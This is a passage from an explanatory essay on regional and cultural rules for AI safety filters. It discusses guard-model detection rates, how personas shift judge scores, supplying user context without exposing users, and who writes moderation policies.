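A filter with regional rules could block a symbol in Germany and allow it in Japan. Zhao and colleagues built a safety test from regional regulations and developed BabelGuard, a guard model that bases its verdicts on policy definitions. One objection is that regulations reflect what a government or a majority wants, so a filter that follows them might block criticism of officials or pictures of gay couples.

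Local law can protect minorities as well as impose censorship. For their test of culture-specific harm, Jang and colleagues drew on both Indian court cases about caste insults and lists of keywords that triggered censorship on online platforms. An operator that is free to choose could adopt rules against caste insults without adopting the censorship lists. A company that must obey a censorship law could at least record the resulting blocks as legal requirements, so that it doesn't count them as harm prevented.

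A filter also has to be able to enforce a regional rule. Kang and colleagues tested guard models on examples based on the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 caught 53% of the violations and the newer Llama Guard 4 only 4%, so a newer version isn't necessarily a remedy. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model caught 79%, but if harmful and harmless examples were equally common, its F1 score implies that it also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Those examples were deliberately difficult, but a regulator who looked only at the share of violations caught would miss these false alarms.

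### Telling the filter about the user

Information about a user's culture could help a filter interpret a message, but it could also lead the filter to stereotype. In the Farsi test, one guard model treated a user as Syrian although the prompt mentioned no nationality. Jang and colleagues cite research showing that assigning a persona to a language model can make its output more toxic and bias its reasoning on unrelated tasks.

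In their own results, cultural knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of a persona. On an existing safety test, an ordinary AI judge gave prompts about health advice an average harm score of 6.8 out of 10. Judges with North American and South Asian personas both gave 3.2, and an East Asian one gave 4.1. Scores for illegal activity stayed close to 8. Since the North American persona lowered the health score as much as the South Asian one, the drop probably has little to do with knowledge of a particular culture. The comparison also doesn't show which scores were right, so the personas may have reduced over-blocking or missed real harm.

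An operator can avoid some of this by writing a policy that describes the symbol instead of the user. For example, the policy could explain that a green cap can be an insult in East Asia and instruct the model to check whether the picture uses it that way. This avoids having to guess the user's region, and Jang and colleagues' knowledge-swap test suggests that a wrong guess can be worse than no guess.

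Some judgements depend on who is speaking and to whom. Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should take as input the context its definition of harm depends on. Mozilla.ai gives the example of advice to contact one's own embassy, which is harmless for most travellers but could lead to the arrest of a political asylum seeker. A filter can catch this only if it knows that the user may be seeking asylum, but supplying that information can expose the user, because a persecuting government would also want it.

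The operator can often supply the context without collecting it from each user. The policy for a refugee chatbot can state that any user may be seeking asylum, and a forum can describe how its members usually talk. Earlier messages can also help the filter tell a friendly use of a slur from an attack without identifying the writer. This works less well on a general service with many communities, where it is harder to avoid choosing between accuracy and privacy.

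### Who writes the policy

Many operators will probably use a ready-made policy instead of writing their own. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) offers policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover romantic roleplay, body ideals and age-restricted goods, among other subjects, according to OpenAI's guide. Families and countries disagree about what is suitable for teenagers in all three areas. OpenAI says the policies draw on research into teenagers' development, which is a better basis than one company's taste, but research can't settle every disagreement about values. If thousands of developers adopt the same text, OpenAI's judgments become the default in places where nobody chose them.

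Platform policies can also be too long for a model to apply well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* puts Bluesky's policy at about 3,000 words and Meta's at about 26,000. According to OpenAI's guide, gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens but seems to work best with 400 to 600, or fewer than 600 English words. An operator would have to cut most of Meta's policy to fit, and could easily drop exceptions that affect few users. To check for this, the operator could run the full and shortened versions on the same posts and compare the false positive rates for each affected group.

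Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, and that a tool should state for whom its definition of harm holds. Filters could follow the same approach, with affected communities helping to write the exceptions and test examples. The communities would still disagree among themselves, as the Oversight Board did about the picture of the Karo woman. A published policy, unlike Meta's confidential exception for Indigenous dress, would let them see and challenge the choice.
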